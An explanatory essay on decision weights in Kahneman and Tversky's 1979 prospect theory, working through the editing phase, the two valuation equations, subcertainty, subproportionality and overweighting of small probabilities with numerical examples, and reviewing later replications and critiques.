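# Decision weights in Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 prospect theory

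## How the 1979 theory values a gamble

Prospect theory describes how people choose between gambles when they know the odds. When the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1979) proposed it in *Prospect Theory*, economists used expected utility theory both as a standard of rational choice and as a description of what people do. Prospect theory was meant to replace it only as a description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) distinguishes descriptive decision theory, which is about the choices people are disposed to make, from normative decision theory, which is about the choices they ought to make. In prospect theory, unlike expected utility theory, people value gains and losses rather than total wealth, and they weight each outcome by a number, the decision weight, that depends on the outcome's probability but need not equal it.

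Kahneman and Tversky call a gamble a prospect. The prospect (x, p; y, q) yields x with probability p, y with probability q, and nothing with the remaining probability. For example, (3,000, .25) is a 25% chance of winning 3,000, and (3,000) is 3,000 for certain.

### Expected utility and the questionnaires

Expected utility goes back to Daniel Bernoulli, who proposed in 1738 that people attach a subjective value, or utility, to each amount of money and judge a gamble by the average of those utilities. As Starmer (2000), in *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory*, recounts, the idea found little favour with modern economists until John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived it from a few axioms about preference in the 1940s. The rule multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the products:

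U = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Expected utility theory multiplies the utility of each outcome by its unaltered probability. Suppose a person can choose between an even chance of 1,000 and 450 for sure, ignoring existing wealth. The gamble is worth 500 on average, so somebody whose utility is proportional to money takes it. Somebody whose utility is the square root of money gets a utility of 0.5 × 31.6 = 15.8 from the gamble and 21.2 from the sure 450, and takes the 450. In this theory, aversion to risk comes from a concave utility function, one that flattens out as the amounts grow. Starmer notes that this one function has to represent any like or dislike of taking chances as well as the person's feelings about money.

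The choice between 450 and an even chance of 1,000 is Kahneman and Tversky's sample question, and their evidence consists of choices like it. Students and university faculty got booklets of at most a dozen problems, imagined that they really faced each one, and marked the option they would take. No real money was at stake. The amounts were in Israeli pounds, and the median family's net income was then about 3,000 a month, so a prize of 4,000 was more than a month's income. Respondents answered anonymously after reading that there was no correct answer, and Kahneman and Tversky varied the order of the problems and which option appeared on the left. For each problem, they report the number of respondents and the percentage who chose each option. They also gave some of the problems to groups in Stockholm and Michigan and found essentially the same pattern.

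Kahneman and Tversky acknowledge that people might choose differently with real money at stake. They defend using hypothetical choices partly on the grounds that the alternatives are worse. Field data allow only crude tests, because nobody can measure the relevant probabilities and utilities well outside the laboratory. Laboratory experiments typically used contrived gambles for small stakes and repeated very similar problems many times. Kahneman and Tversky also assume that people often know how they would act and have no special reason to hide it. Their data bear mainly on majorities. When 65 per cent of respondents choose one option, the theory has to reproduce that choice, although the other 35 per cent chose differently.

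### Editing

The theory divides a choice into two phases, editing and evaluation. The person first simplifies and recodes the prospects on offer, then values the edited prospects and picks the one with the highest value.

Coding turns outcomes into gains and losses relative to a reference point, usually the person's present assets. But someone who has just lost 2,000 in a business venture, and has not yet got used to the loss, may still use their assets before the loss as the reference point. Offered a choice between a sure gain of 1,000 and an even chance of gaining 2,000, they may treat it as a choice between a sure loss of 1,000 and an even chance of losing 2,000.

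Combination adds up the probabilities of identical outcomes, so that (200, .25; 200, .25) becomes (200, .50). Segregation separates the certain part of a prospect from the risky part. In (300, .80; 200, .20), the person gains at least 200, so they see a sure 200 plus an 80 per cent chance of 100 more. Likewise, (−400, .40; −100, .60) becomes a sure loss of 100 and a 40 per cent risk of losing another 300. Rounding turns (101, .49) into an even chance of 100. People may also drop extremely unlikely outcomes at this stage, and reject any option that they notice is plainly worse than another.

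Cancellation applies to two or more prospects and discards whatever they share. Suppose the choice is between (200, .20; 100, .50; −50, .30) and (200, .20; 150, .50; −100, .30). Both include a 20 per cent chance of 200, and discarding it leaves a choice between (100, .50; −50, .30) and (150, .50; −100, .30).

Kahneman and Tversky use a two-stage game, Problem 10, to show that cancellation can reverse a preference. The first stage has a .75 chance of ending the game with nothing and a .25 chance of leading to the second. Players who reach the second stage get either 3,000 for sure or an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, but they must choose between the two before the game starts. Over the whole game, the choice is therefore between a .25 chance of 3,000 and a .25 × .80 = .20 chance of 4,000. Problem 4 offered the same two prospects without stages, and only 35 per cent of 95 respondents chose the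 3,000. In the two-stage game, 78 per cent of 141 respondents chose it.

Kahneman and Tversky explain the difference by cancellation. Both options share the first stage, so people ignored it and compared 3,000 for sure with an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. When 95 respondents faced that comparison with no first stage, 80 per cent took the 3,000, close to the 78 per cent in the game. Kahneman and Tversky also point out that a single first-stage draw serves both options in the game, so a player who fails to win the 3,000 would have failed to win the 4,000 too, whereas the prospects in Problem 4 are independent gambles. On either account, people's preferences depended on something besides the final outcomes and their probabilities, which expected utility theory does not allow.

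Editing is the least precisely specified part of the theory. One operation can allow or prevent another, so the edited prospects may depend on the order of operations, for which Kahneman and Tversky give no general rule. They discuss only problems where they think it reasonable to assume that there is nothing left to edit or that the edited form is clear.

### Evaluation

Two functions then determine the gamble's value. One of them, the value function v, gives the subjective value of a gain or loss, with v(0) = 0 at the reference point. Kahneman and Tversky based their case for valuing gains and losses, rather than total wealth, largely on a pair of problems given to different groups. Seventy people imagined that they had received 1,000 on top of whatever they owned, and chose between a further 500 for sure and an even chance of a further 1,000. Of these, 84 per cent took the sure 500. Another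 68 people imagined that they had received 2,000, and chose between losing 500 for sure and an even chance of losing 1,000. In this group, 69 per cent chose the gamble. In terms of final wealth, both groups had the same choice between a sure 1,500 and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000, on top of what they already owned. People seem to have ignored the initial bonus and compared only the changes that followed it.

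The function v is normally concave for gains and often convex for losses, so each extra pound gained or lost matters less the further one already is from the reference point. For example, the difference between winning 100 and 200 seems larger than that between winning 1,100 and 1,200. The function is also steeper for losses than for gains. Most people dislike an even bet to win or lose the same sum, and they generally dislike it more as the sum grows.

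The weighting function π turns a stated probability p into a decision weight π(p). It rises with p, and π(0) = 0 and π(1) = 1. If a prospect leaves some chance of getting nothing, or has a gain on one side and a loss on the other, its value is

V(x, p; y, q) = π(p)v(x) + π(q)v(y)  (equation 1)

If π(p) = p, the equation reduces to the old expectation rule, applied to gains and losses. One can also use the equation to learn about v from choices without knowing π. In one problem, 82 per cent of 68 respondents preferred (4,000, .25; 2,000, .25) to (6,000, .25). Every outcome has the same weight, π(.25), so the weight cancels and the preference implies that v(4,000) + v(2,000) exceeds v(6,000), as it does if v is concave for gains. When the gains were replaced with losses, 70 per cent of 64 respondents preferred the gamble with the single loss of 6,000, which fits a v that is convex for losses.

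π measures how much a person values a chance of a prize relative to the prize for certain, not how likely the person thinks the prize is. Suppose a toss of a fair coin pays 1,000 or nothing. Any reasonable person puts the chance of winning at one half, and one can check this by asking, or by seeing whether the person cares which side to bet on. By equation 1, π(.50) is the value of this bet divided by the value of 1,000 for certain. Someone who knows the odds can still find the bet less than half as attractive as the certain 1,000. If the ratio is .47, a bet on heads and a bet on tails each get a weight of .47. These weights add up to .94, whereas the probabilities of heads and tails must add up to 1.

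Others had replaced probabilities with weights before Kahneman and Tversky, who credit the proposal to the psychologist Ward Edwards. They credit the concept of a decision weight to the economist William Fellner, who used it to explain why people avoid gambles with unclear odds. *The History of Prospect Theory for Risk and Its Future for Ambiguity* (Wakker, 2025) traces the practice to the first experiment on risky choice, which the psychologists Preston and Baratta published in 1948. Economists commonly attributed Preston and Baratta's analysis to a lack of understanding, because they considered it mathematically proved that attitudes to risk belonged in the utility function.

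Suppose, for illustration, that π(p) = 0.02 + 0.9p for every p strictly between 0 and 1. The function is made up to keep the arithmetic simple and is not an estimate of anybody's weights. It gives π(.50) = .47. Let v(x) = x, so that any difference between the gamble's value and its average payoff comes from the weights. An even chance of 1,000 is then worth 470, and a person with these weights would give it up for a sure 480 even though v is linear. Kahneman and Tversky report that most people value this gamble the same as a sure sum between 300 and 400. With these weights, a concave v would have to account for the rest of the discount from the average payoff of 500.

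Equation 1 does not apply to a prospect that is certain to pay something. The prospect (400, .25; 100, .75) pays at least 100 whatever happens, and in the editing phase the person has already set that 100 apart. For two gains with x > y > 0, or two losses with x < y < 0, where p + q = 1, the theory has a second rule:

V(x, p; y, q) = v(y) + π(p)[v(x) − v(y)]  (equation 2)

The sure part counts in full, and the decision weight applies only to the extra value at stake. (That extra value is v(400) − v(100), which for a curved v differs from v(300).) In the example π(.25) is .245 and π(.75) is .695, and the results are these:

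| Rule | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | .25 × 400 + .75 × 100 | 175 |
| Equation 2 | 100 + .245 × 300 | 173.5 |
| Equation 1, misapplied | .245 × 400 + .695 × 100 | 167.5 |

The last two rows differ by 6 because the two weights add up to .94. The misapplied sum therefore includes only 94 of the 100 that the person is certain to receive.

### More than two outcomes

Under the separable formula, the value of every prospect is the sum of π(p)v(x) over all its outcomes, whether or not some gain or loss is certain. People often mistake this formula for the 1979 theory. The two agree whenever a prospect leaves some chance of nothing or mixes gains with losses. When the possible outcomes are all gains or all losses, the theory uses equation 2, which gives a different value from the separable formula unless π(p) and π(1 − p) add up to 1.

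Kahneman and Tversky wrote both equations for prospects with at most two non-zero outcomes. They called the extension to any number of outcomes straightforward and did not write it out in general. If all the outcomes are gains, the extended calculation starts with the full value of the smallest gain. Each larger gain then adds the difference between its value and the value of the smallest gain, multiplied by the weight of its own probability. If all the outcomes are losses, the calculation is the same but starts from the smallest loss. If the prospect contains both gains and losses, its value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its weight. The same rules cover a chance of nothing, because zero then counts as the smallest gain or loss and v(0) = 0.

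With the illustrative weights, (400, .25; 200, .25; 100, .50) comes to 100 + .245 × 300 + .245 × 100 = 198. The separable formula gives 194, and the expected value is 200.

Researchers still dispute which formula should be called the 1979 theory. In a 2020 experiment, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Charles Sprenger used the separable formula. Wakker (2024), in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger (2023)*, objects that this formula violates equation 2 and so cannot be a generalisation of it, and that Kahneman and Tversky had written down their weighting rule for many outcomes in a 1975 working paper. By his account, Bernheim and Sprenger replied that the two had dropped that rule by 1979. Wakker considers the rule unsound too, and his complaint is about the label. He seems to be right about that, because the 1979 article still uses the rule. In a proof about insurance, Kahneman and Tversky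 value a prospect with three different losses by what they call "the natural extension of equation 2". The smallest loss counts in full, and each of the two larger losses adds its excess over the smallest, multiplied by the weight of its own probability.

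## Subcertainty and subproportionality

Equation 2 is necessary only because π(p) and π(1 − p) need not add up to 1. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that the two weights add up to less than 1 whenever 0 < p < 1, and called this property subcertainty. They inferred it from a pair of problems based on the economist Maurice Allais's 1953 counterexample to expected utility theory.

### Subcertainty

In Problem 1, 72 people chose between 2,400 for sure and a gamble with a .33 chance of 2,500, a .66 chance of 2,400 and a .01 chance of nothing. Of these people, 82 per cent chose the sure 2,400. In Problem 2, they chose between a .33 chance of 2,500 and a .34 chance of 2,400, and 83 per cent chose the chance of 2,500. Sixty-one per cent made the majority choice in both problems.

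Anyone who makes both choices violates expected utility theory. Taking a .66 chance of 2,400 away from each option in Problem 1 produces Problem 2. In expected utility theory, this subtracts .66u(2,400) from the expected utility of each option, so it cannot change which option is preferred. For most respondents, the subtraction reduced the appeal of the sure 2,400 more than that of the other option, presumably because it turned a certainty into a gamble.

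Equation 1 turns the two choices into a statement about weights:

| Inequality | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| v(2,400) > π(.66)v(2,400) + π(.33)v(2,500) | the choice in Problem 1 |
| [1 − π(.66)]v(2,400) > π(.33)v(2,500) | collecting the 2,400 terms |
| π(.33)v(2,500) > π(.34)v(2,400) | the choice in Problem 2 |
| [1 − π(.66)]v(2,400) > π(.34)v(2,400) | joining the two inequalities above |
| π(.66) + π(.34) < 1 | dividing by v(2,400) and rearranging |

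Both values cancel, so the result holds for any v that gives 2,400 a positive value.

A person can have subcertain weights and still choose consistently, so subcertainty does not imply the Allais pattern. The pattern appears only if v(2,400)/v(2,500) lies between π(.33)/[1 − π(.66)] and π(.33)/π(.34). With the example function, π(p) = 0.02 + 0.9p, these limits are .82 and .97. If v(x) = x, the ratio is .96 and the function reproduces both majority choices. If v is the square root of x, the ratio is .98, and a person with the same weights chooses the 2,400 option both times.

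The derivation also covers only one pair of probabilities, .66 and .34. Allais's original example gives the same result for .89 and .11, and Kahneman and Tversky cite other researchers' data for a few more values. Their claim that subcertainty holds for every p is an extrapolation. The example function does have this property for every p, because its weights for p and 1 − p always add up to 0.94.

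Kahneman and Tversky concluded from subcertainty that preferences respond too little to changes in probability. Strictly, this conclusion requires another assumption. If π(p) = p², the weights of p and 1 − p add up to less than 1, but raising the probability from .40 to .60 still raises the weight by .20, from .16 to .36. If π(p) is also at least p at the lower of the two probabilities, the weight must rise by less than the probability does. In the example function, the weight rises by .18 between .40 and .60. The function makes up the difference at the two ends of the scale, where the weight jumps from 0 to .02 as soon as an outcome becomes possible and from .92 to 1 when it becomes certain.

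A thought experiment that Kahneman and Tversky credit to the economist Richard Zeckhauser illustrates the same point. Someone forced to play Russian roulette can pay to have one bullet removed. Most people feel they would pay much more to go from one bullet to none than from four to three, although both remove a one-in-six chance of death. On economic grounds they should pay more in the four-bullet case, because money is worth less to someone who will probably not live to spend it. With the example weights, removing the only bullet lowers the weight on death by .17, and removing one of four lowers it by .15.

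### Subproportionality

Subproportionality is a property of the ratios of decision weights, whereas subcertainty concerns their sums. Kahneman and Tversky inferred subproportionality from pairs of problems in which both chances of winning shrink by the same factor. In Problem 3, 80 per cent of respondents chose a sure 3,000 over a .80 chance of 4,000. Problem 4 divided both probabilities by four, and 65 per cent preferred a .20 chance of 4,000 to a .25 chance of 3,000. Economists call this reversal the common ratio effect.

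Preferences also reversed when neither option was certain. Of 66 respondents, 86 per cent preferred (3,000, .90) to (6,000, .45) in Problem 7, but 73 per cent preferred (6,000, .001) to (3,000, .002) in Problem 8. The same reversal occurred when the prizes were holidays instead of money. Most respondents (78 per cent) preferred a certain week in England to a 50 per cent chance of a three-week tour of England, France and Italy, but 67 per cent preferred a 5 per cent chance of the longer tour to a 10 per cent chance of the week in England.

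Kahneman and Tversky rule out a dislike of variance as the explanation for Problems 3 and 4 by turning the prizes into losses. Such a dislike would count heavily against the .80 gamble in Problem 3 but hardly distinguish the two gambles in Problem 4. With losses, 92 per cent chose a .80 risk of losing 4,000 over a sure loss of 3,000, even though the sure loss has no variance and is smaller than the average loss from the risk.

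Their general rule is that if a person is indifferent between (x, p) and (y, pq), then multiplying both probabilities by some r below 1 never makes (x, pr) the preferred prospect. Here y is the larger prize. Indifference means that π(p)v(x) = π(pq)v(y), so v(x)/v(y) equals π(pq)/π(p). After the scaling, π(pr)v(x) is at most π(pqr)v(y), so v(x)/v(y) is at most π(pqr)/π(pr). Hence

π(pq)/π(p) ≤ π(pqr)/π(pr)

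For a fixed ratio of two probabilities, the ratio of their weights is closer to 1 when both probabilities are low. This is subproportionality.

Subproportionality is equivalent to log π being a convex function of log p. Multiplying two probabilities by the same fraction r moves both the same distance to the left on a logarithmic scale, and subproportionality requires the gap between their log weights to shrink. The curve must therefore be flatter on the left. In the example function, a 1 per cent increase in p raises the weight by about 0.97 per cent at p = .80 but by only 0.08 per cent at p = .002.

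To reproduce a pair of majority choices, the ratio of the two prizes' values has to fall between the two weight ratios:

| Problems | Weight ratio, high probabilities | Value ratio if v(x) = x | Value ratio if v(x) = x^0.9 | Weight ratio, low probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | π(.80)/π(1) = .740 | .750 | .772 | π(.20)/π(.25) = .816 |
| 7 and 8 | π(.45)/π(.90) = .512 | .500 | .536 | π(.001)/π(.002) = .959 |

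With v(x) = x, the example weights fit the majority choices in Problems 3 and 4. They fail in Problem 7, where the .45 chance of 6,000 is worth 2,550 and the .90 chance of 3,000 is worth 2,490. The majority chose the .90 chance, which requires v(3,000)/v(6,000) to exceed .512, so v must be slightly concave. With v(x) = x^0.9, which is concave enough, the same weights also reproduce the majority choices in Problems 1 and 2.

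Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, built a formula for π from the ratio pattern. Suppose a person is indifferent between 10,000 for sure and a 1/2 chance of 30,000, and also between a 1/2 chance of 10,000 and a 1/6 chance of 30,000. (Under expected utility theory the last figure would have to be 1/4.) Prelec assumes that the pattern survives when every probability is squared. If some other sum for sure is as good as a 1/4 chance of 30,000, then a 1/4 chance of that sum is as good as a 1/36 chance of 30,000. Together with subproportionality and some technical conditions, this leads to

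π(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α), with α between 0 and 1

Squaring any probability multiplies the logarithm of its weight by 2^α. So if two pairs of probabilities have the same ratio of weights, the ratios remain equal when all four probabilities are squared. The indifferences above imply an α of about .73. As α approaches 1, the weights approach the probabilities. For every α, the weight equals the probability at 1/e, or about .37.

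Prelec's formula is subproportional everywhere but not subcertain everywhere. With α = .73, π(.50) + π(.50) = .93, but π(.01) + π(.99) = 1.01. Accepting the ratio evidence therefore does not commit someone to subcertainty at probabilities near 0 and 1, where Problems 1 and 2 provide no evidence about it.

### Replications and noise

Ruggeri et al. (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, gave 17 of the 1979 problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. Everyone answered all 17 online, in random order. The amounts were again hypothetical and were scaled to local household incomes. By their count, 94 per cent of the problems replicated. Of the 16 significant majorities from 1979, 15 reappeared, and the one problem without a significant majority again had none. In addition, 12 of 13 comparisons between pairs of problems replicated. The shifts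 between Problems 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 7 and 8 appeared in every country. Most effects (77 per cent) were smaller than in 1979.

Only the majority in Problem 4 disappeared, with 51 per cent choosing the .20 chance of 4,000, down from 65 per cent. People still moved towards the larger prize when the probabilities fell, but they ended up almost evenly split between the two options. Across all 13 comparisons, about 47 per cent of the pairs of answers violated expected utility theory in the direction that prospect theory allows, and about 9 per cent violated it in the opposite direction.

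A shift in choices between two problems does not necessarily mean that anyone's preferences violate expected utility theory. Dividing both probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so people who sometimes choose carelessly will make more mistakes. For example, 60 per cent of a group might prefer the smaller prize in both problems and 40 per cent the larger. If the 60 per cent pick the smaller prize 90 per cent of the time at high probabilities and 63 per cent of the time at low ones, and the others never pick it at high probabilities but do so 15 per cent of the time at low ones, the smaller prize gets 54 per cent of all choices at high probabilities and 44 per cent at low ones.

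Mistakes of this kind can produce only a limited shift in choices, though. If everyone picks what they prefer at least half the time, and lower probabilities only bring choices closer to a coin toss, the smaller prize's share at high probabilities can be at most twice its share at low ones. In Problem 8, 27 per cent chose the smaller prize, which allows at most 54 per cent in Problem 7, but the actual figure was 86. Problems 3 and 4 are less clear. The 35 per cent in Problem 4 allows up to 70 per cent in Problem 3, and the actual figure was 80, a gap that could be chance in a sample of 95. In the 2020 replication, about half chose the smaller prize in Problem 4, so mistakes could account for almost any majority in Problem 3.

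McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid the problem by asking 900 people for valuations instead of choices, and found no systematic common ratio preference. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that valuations are also biased under many models of random choice. They prefer to count an effect only when the majority switches from one prize to the other. By that standard, 41 per cent of 143 earlier experiments show the common ratio effect and 7 per cent show its reverse. The test is sensible for one person who chooses repeatedly, but weaker for groups, since the imaginary group above would pass it.

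The imbalance between 41 and 7 per cent is still hard to dismiss, but it comes from a narrow range of problems. About a third of the 143 experiments used the probabilities of Problems 3 and 4. Fehr-Duda and Epper (2012), in *Probability and Risk*, had already noted that most tests include a sure option, so the evidence is much stronger for a special effect of certainty than for subproportionality across the whole scale.

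The Allais pattern has a more mixed record. According to *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, a reanalysis of 81 experimental designs found the pattern in 38, no effect in 27 and the reverse in 16. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, split those experiments by the probabilities they used. The pattern was 17 percentage points more common than its reverse in experiments that used Allais's own probabilities, and 3 points less common than its reverse in the others.

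They then ran an experiment with 2,102 people and 20 combinations of probabilities, and paid one participant in five according to one of their answers. Participants stated what prize H, with probability p of winning it, they would find as good as a smaller sum M for sure. They also stated the H they would need if both probabilities were multiplied by r. Near the probabilities of Problems 3 and 4, participants needed a smaller H after the scaling, as subproportionality requires, so the effect does not depend on the stakes being hypothetical. But the effect shrank as r rose and was gone at r = .5 and r = .8, whereas subproportionality requires it for every r below 1.

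The results for subcertainty are worse for the theory. Participants also compared M for sure with a gamble that paid H with probability pr and M with probability 1 − r. Problem 1 has this form, with r = .34. By the same derivation as before, the Allais pattern means that π(r) + π(1 − r) is less than 1, and the reverse pattern means that it is more than 1. This sum depends only on r, but the answers depended little on r and heavily on p. There was a small Allais effect when p was high and a substantial reverse effect when p was low.

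Kahneman and Tversky had warned against inferring weights from bids, because people sometimes choose one gamble but bid more for the other. The same participants also showed this pattern in direct choices, so the conflict with the theory does not depend on bids. No sum can be both below and above 1, so if these averages reflect individual preferences, no weighting function π makes equation 1 fit them.

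## Very small probabilities: overweighted or ignored

Under subcertainty, π(p) and π(1 − p) sum to less than 1, but one of the two weights can still exceed its probability. Kahneman and Tversky propose that very small probabilities are generally overweighted, meaning that π(p) > p.

### Long shots and small premiums

In Problem 14, 72 per cent of 72 people chose a .001 chance of 5,000 over a sure 5, which is what the gamble pays on average. In Problem 14′, 83 per cent of 72 people chose a sure loss of 5 over a .001 chance of losing 5,000. The first choice is like buying a lottery ticket, and the second is like paying an insurance premium.

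By equation 1, the majority choice in Problem 14 means that π(.001)v(5,000) exceeds v(5), so π(.001) exceeds v(5)/v(5,000). If v is concave for gains, v(5) is at least a thousandth of v(5,000), so π(.001) exceeds .001. Problem 14′ gives the same result if v is convex for losses.

The inference depends on that curvature. If v(x) were x^1.1, the ratio v(5)/v(5,000) would be .0005, and a person who used unaltered probabilities would also take the gamble. Kahneman and Tversky had evidence, independent of π, that v is concave, but it came from gains of 2,000 to 6,000. Five pounds was about a six-hundredth of a family's monthly income. Someone who treats so small a sum as almost nothing will give it up for a chance of winning 5,000, and will also pay it to avoid a risk of losing 5,000, without overweighting the small probability.

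Overweighting is also not enough to make someone gamble. The example function, π(p) = 0.02 + 0.9p, gives a .001 chance a weight of .021. If v(x) = x^0.9, the weight has to exceed only about .002 for a person to prefer a .001 chance of 5,000 to a sure 5, so the person gambles. If v is the square root of x, the weight has to exceed about .032, so a person with the same decision weights takes the sure 5. The curvature of v discourages both gambling and insurance, while the overweighting of small probabilities encourages both.

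Overweighting differs from overestimation, which is a mistaken belief about how likely something is. Suppose that one house in 1,000 burns down each year and a homeowner thinks the figure is one in 200. With this overestimate, the weight on a fire in the example function is π(.005) = .0245. If the homeowner learns the true figure, the weight falls to .0209, which is still about 21 times the true probability. Kahneman and Tversky assume that their respondents accepted the stated odds, so overestimation should play no part in Problems 14 and 14′. They note that overestimation and overweighting may both increase the impact of rare events outside the laboratory.

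### Subadditivity

Halving a small probability seems to remove less than half of its weight. In Problem 8, most respondents preferred a .001 chance of 6,000 to a .002 chance of 3,000, so π(.001)/π(.002) exceeds v(3,000)/v(6,000). If v is concave for gains, the second ratio is more than one half, so π(.001) is more than half of π(.002). In Problem 8′, where the same amounts were losses, 70 per cent of 66 respondents preferred a .002 risk of losing 3,000 to a .001 risk of losing 6,000. This implies the same result if v is convex for losses.

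Kahneman and Tversky generalise this to π(rp) > rπ(p) for any r between 0 and 1, and call the property subadditivity. They propose it only for small p, because they take the choices in Problem 7 and its version with losses as a sign that it need not hold for large p. But those choices do not show that it fails there, because the example function satisfies the inequality for every p below 1 and, with v(x) = x^0.9, reproduces the majority choice in Problem 7.

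In mathematics, subadditivity usually means that π(p + q) is less than π(p) + π(q). The 1979 condition implies this one. It requires π(p) to exceed the fraction p/(p + q) of π(p + q), and π(q) to exceed the remaining fraction, so their sum exceeds π(p + q). The converse is not true. Suppose that chances of one, two and three in 1,000 have weights of .010, .011 and .019. These weights are subadditive in the usual sense, but the weight for two in 1,000 is less than two-thirds of the weight for three, which violates the 1979 condition.

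If π is continuous and increasing between 0 and 1, overweighting at p and subproportionality together imply that π(rp) > rπ(p). Suppose instead that the weight fell at least in proportion when the probability fell from p to rp. Under subproportionality, the same percentage change in probability changes the weight by a larger percentage at higher probabilities, so the weight would also rise at least in proportion above p. Since π(p) is already greater than p, the weight would then exceed 1 before the probability reached 1, which is impossible.

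### Probabilistic insurance

Kahneman and Tversky used this property to explain why people dislike a kind of insurance that they should accept under expected utility theory. In Problem 9, 95 Stanford students imagined being undecided about insuring property because the policy was barely worth its premium. They then considered a second policy, for which they would pay half the premium up front. If damage occurred on an odd day of the month, they would pay the other half and the company would cover the loss. If it occurred on an even day, they would get their payment back and bear the loss themselves. Eighty per cent of the students refused the second policy.

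A person with a concave utility function should accept it. Let p be the probability of damage, and set the utility of present wealth at 1 and the utility after an uninsured loss at 0. Being undecided about full insurance then means that paying the whole premium leaves a utility of 1 − p. Because utility is concave, paying half the premium leaves more than the midpoint between 1 and 1 − p, which is 1 − p/2. The expected utility of the second policy is therefore more than

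(p/2)(1 − p) + (1 − p)(1 − p/2) = 1 − p

The right-hand side is the utility of full insurance.

Decision weights can reverse this. With the example function and v(x) = x, a .01 risk of losing 10,000 has a weight of .029, so a person would pay at most 290 for full insurance. Under the half-price policy, the person loses at least 145, and this sure loss counts in full. The person adds to this .0245 × 145 for the chance of paying the second half of the premium and .0245 × 9,855 for the chance of bearing the loss. The total is 390, which is worse than paying 290 for full insurance, even though the half-price policy costs only 195 on average. Paying half the premium halves the risk but lowers its weight only from .029 to .0245.

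Problem 9 is not independent evidence for subadditivity, though. If v is convex for losses, losing half the premium hurts more than half as much as losing all of it, which is enough to make the person refuse even if π(p) = p.

Many precautions, like probabilistic insurance, reduce a risk without eliminating it. Kahneman and Tversky mention burglar alarms, replacing old tyres and giving up smoking. They also conjecture that people would prefer a policy that is certain to cover theft but excludes fire over one that covers every kind of damage only some of the time, even if the chance of an uncovered loss were the same.

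In Russian roulette, too, people value eliminating a risk more than reducing it. With the example weights, removing the only bullet lowers the weight on death by .02 more than removing one of four does, because the weighting function jumps at zero.

### The ends of the scale

Kahneman and Tversky drew π with similar jumps near both ends. They suggested that if people give an event any weight at all, there may be a limit to how small that weight can be. Similarly, a "quantum of doubt" may keep the weight of any uncertain event well below 1. In the example function, a one-in-a-billion chance has a weight of about .02.

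A weighting function does not have to behave like this. Prelec's formula also overweights small probabilities, but its weights shrink towards zero as the probabilities do. The table shows what a chance of 5,000 is worth under each function if v(x) = x:

| Chance of 5,000 | Expected value | Example function | Prelec's formula, α = .73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 5 | 104.5 | 83 |
| One in a million | 0.005 | 100 | 5.6 |
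| One in a billion | 0.000005 | 100 | 0.54 |

All of these values become zero if the person discards the chance of winning during editing. People may also treat an extremely likely outcome as certain. Kahneman and Tversky accept that people therefore either ignore or overweight highly unlikely events, and either neglect or exaggerate the difference between high probability and certainty. They attribute this to people's limited ability to understand extreme probabilities, and conclude that π is not well behaved near its end-points.

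Kahneman and Tversky give no threshold below which people discard an outcome, and no other rule for when they do so. With the example weights, the theory can therefore value the one-in-a-billion chance at either 100 or nothing. If someone pays to avoid a remote disaster, the theory can explain this by saying the person overweighted it, and if they pay nothing, by saying they discarded it. Predicting which will happen requires independent evidence of how the person edited the choice.

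Kahneman and Tversky said that their theory fell far short of a full account of real gambling and insurance. People often insure against risks of medium probability, even though the theory does not predict overweighting there and the convexity of v for losses favours taking the risk. They sometimes ignore small probabilities of disaster entirely. Minor changes in wording can also greatly change how attractive insurance looks. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that a full account would have to consider the value of security, social norms of prudence, the unpleasantness of many small payments, and what people have been led to believe about the risks.

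### Overweighting without risk

People who know the odds and still overweight a small chance may like long shots, or they may be bad at working out what a gamble is worth. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tried to separate these explanations by removing the risk and keeping the arithmetic. Participants saw 100 boxes, with $25 in 10 of them, for example, and nothing in the rest. In the lottery version, they would receive the contents of one box drawn at random. In the riskless version, which Oprea calls a mirror, they would receive the total of all the boxes divided by 100, or $2.50 for certain. Anyone who values this mirror at more or less than $2.50 is making a mistake.

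The main experiment had 184 online participants, who valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors by choosing between each one and a list of simple alternatives. They overvalued lotteries with a low chance of a gain and undervalued those with a high chance, and the pattern reversed for losses. The pattern was about 97 per cent as strong in the mirrors. People who showed it more in one version also tended to show it more in the other, with a correlation of .62 (which also covers two tasks that mixed gains with losses). Only 14 per cent of participants showed the pattern in lotteries but not in mirrors. Oprea concluded that much of what looks like probability weighting is a mistake people make because lotteries are hard to value. The lowest probability in the experiment was 10 per cent, a hundred times the one in Problem 14.

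Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed the data and blamed a confusing design. Three-quarters of the participants had made at least one error in the comprehension questions. Among those who had made none, the median value of a mirror was its expected value, while the median values of lotteries followed prospect theory. On the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn added that 21 per cent of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10 per cent chance of $25 above a 90 per cent chance of the same amount. In earlier studies, about 3 per cent of participants gave such answers.

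When participants are confused, their random answers can look like probability weighting. Most of the amounts on a list running up to $25 are between $2.50 and $22.50, so somebody who picks one at random will usually overvalue a 10 per cent chance of $25 and undervalue a 90 per cent chance. As Data Colada points out, a choice between two options does not have this bias, because random answers move the result towards an even split. Random answers therefore cannot explain the majorities of 72 and 83 per cent in Problems 14 and 14′, although a mistake that most people share could.

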